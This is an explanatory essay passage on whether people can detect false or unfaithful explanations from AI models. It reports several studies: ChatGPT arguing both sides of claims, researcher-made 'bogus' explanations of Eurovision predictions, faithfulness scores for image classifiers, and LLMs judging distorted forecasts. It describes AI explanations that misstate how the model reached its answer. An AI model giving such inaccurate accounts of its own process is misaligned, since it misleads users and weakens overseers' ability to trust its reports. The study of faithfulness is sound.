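Showing an alternative gives readers a reason to doubt a fluent text. When people saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, they were right 56% of the time on the claims where its ordinary explanation was wrong. In 41.8% of their comments, they described choosing the stronger side. Another 26.9% of the comments were about cases where both texts supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other. In Sharma and colleagues' survey on headline writing, participants likewise ranked false explanations below ordinary ones when they saw them side by side.

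But the alternative must contain something that helps the reader choose. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, ChatGPT's supporting text put him third and its opposing text put him fifth, both with 2,326 wins. A reader who doesn't follow baseball could only guess. Readers' accuracy also fell from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT argued both sides of claims that its ordinary explanation had got right. Part of that drop may have happened because readers no longer had a single AI verdict to copy.

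### False accounts of the model's own process

None of these aids works well when an explanation misstates how the model reached its answer. The table shows what a reader would need in order to detect each kind of fault.

| Fault | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Wrong fact about the world | A source, or the reader's own knowledge |
| Contradiction | The text itself |
| Missing step | Knowledge of what a complete argument needs |
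| No informative content | The text itself, especially beside a real explanation |
| Wrong account of the model's process | The model's answers to altered questions, or evidence from inside it |

Spillner and colleagues tested explanations of the last kind, which they call *bogus*, meaning plausible texts with no connection to the prediction. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw predictions that supposedly came from an AI and could change their guesses. The researchers had made up the predictions, and half were wrong. Half of the participants also saw explanations, which ChatGPT wrote around a line of the lyrics that the researchers had picked at random and presented as the biggest influence on the prediction.

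Participants knew the AI was supposed to use only the artist, country and lyrics. Yet some explanations cited the singer's emotional delivery or an upbeat tempo, which can't be determined from that information. Nobody pointed this out. In written answers from 23 participants, most found the explanations plausible, and a few listed the melody or instruments among the things the AI had considered. One person noticed that the explanations contradicted each other from song to song.

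The bogus explanations didn't make people follow the AI more, as participants switched to its prediction in only 8% of disagreements with or without one. Self-reported trust was higher with explanations (a median of −0.22 against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people completed that questionnaire, and Spillner and colleagues found no statistical differences. The study had no faithful explanations, so it can't show whether people would have distinguished them from bogus ones. It does show that people can overlook a clue even when they have all the information needed to spot it.

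Usually there is no such clue. Let $d$ be everything the reader can see, including the explanation. After reading it, the odds that the explanation is false should be

$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid d)}{P(\text{true}\mid d)}=\frac{P(d\mid\text{false})}{P(d\mid\text{true})}\times\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}$$

A contradiction makes the first ratio on the right large, because true explanations rarely contain one. A false account of the process may leave the ratio close to 1, and the reader about as suspicious as before, since a model can write the same sensible reasons whether or not they determined its answer. In Siegel and colleagues' example of the greyish building, the explanation that the man was sweeping outdoors looked reasonable. The researchers found its fault only by comparing the model's answers to two versions of the question.

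Careful readers can't always tell whether an explanation is faithful, since the same words can be faithful for one model and unfaithful for another. Checking the facts doesn't help either, because a true statement may have had no influence on the answer. A second explanation from the same model may be just as unfaithful.

One alternative is to tell readers how faithful an explanation is. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, who had to recommend or reject imaginary image classifiers. Each explanation was a highlighted area of a picture, not text. The area was either relevant or irrelevant, and the explanation came with a faithfulness score close to 0 or 1. The doctors were the experts on chest X-rays. They were the laypeople for telling male butterflies from females, which the researchers taught only to the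 students.

Laypeople's trust tended to follow the faithfulness score, while experts' trust followed whether the highlighted area matched their own knowledge. Because laypeople saw the score, their results don't show that they can detect unfaithful explanations on their own. Experts had good reason to reject a model when a faithful explanation showed that it relied on an irrelevant area. They were mistaken, though, to trust a model because an unfaithful explanation highlighted the right area, since the low score meant that the model had probably used something else.

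The layperson results are weak. Not all were significant, and Han and colleagues kept only laypeople who had misclassified all four pictures in a task. Someone guessing between two options would do that once in 16 attempts, so the analysis may have included very few people, or people who had confused the two categories. Han and colleagues also report a significance threshold of 0.0001, although dividing 0.05 by their 36 tests gives about 0.0014, so they may have dismissed some real effects. All the expert results were significant even at the stricter threshold.

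An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. In another of Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, the forecasting program received distorted data, with unusually low electricity use in cold seasons and high use in warm ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 described how the program had used those numbers but didn't warn that they were strange. When the two models then judged whether each forecast was reliable, they caught 30% of the bad ones without an explanation and 15% with one. These readers were again models, but the result shows that an accurate account of a process can make its bad output look reasonable.

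An interface could help people catch false explanations of how a model reached its answer by showing how the answer changes when the details do. If the explanation for rejecting a job applicant is lack of experience, the reader could see the model's decision for the same applicant with five more years of experience, and again with a different name. If the decision changed only with the name, that would contradict the explanation, and readers could not have discovered this from the explanation alone. A study could show some readers only the explanations and others the extra decisions as well, then measure how often each group spots the unfaithful explanations.
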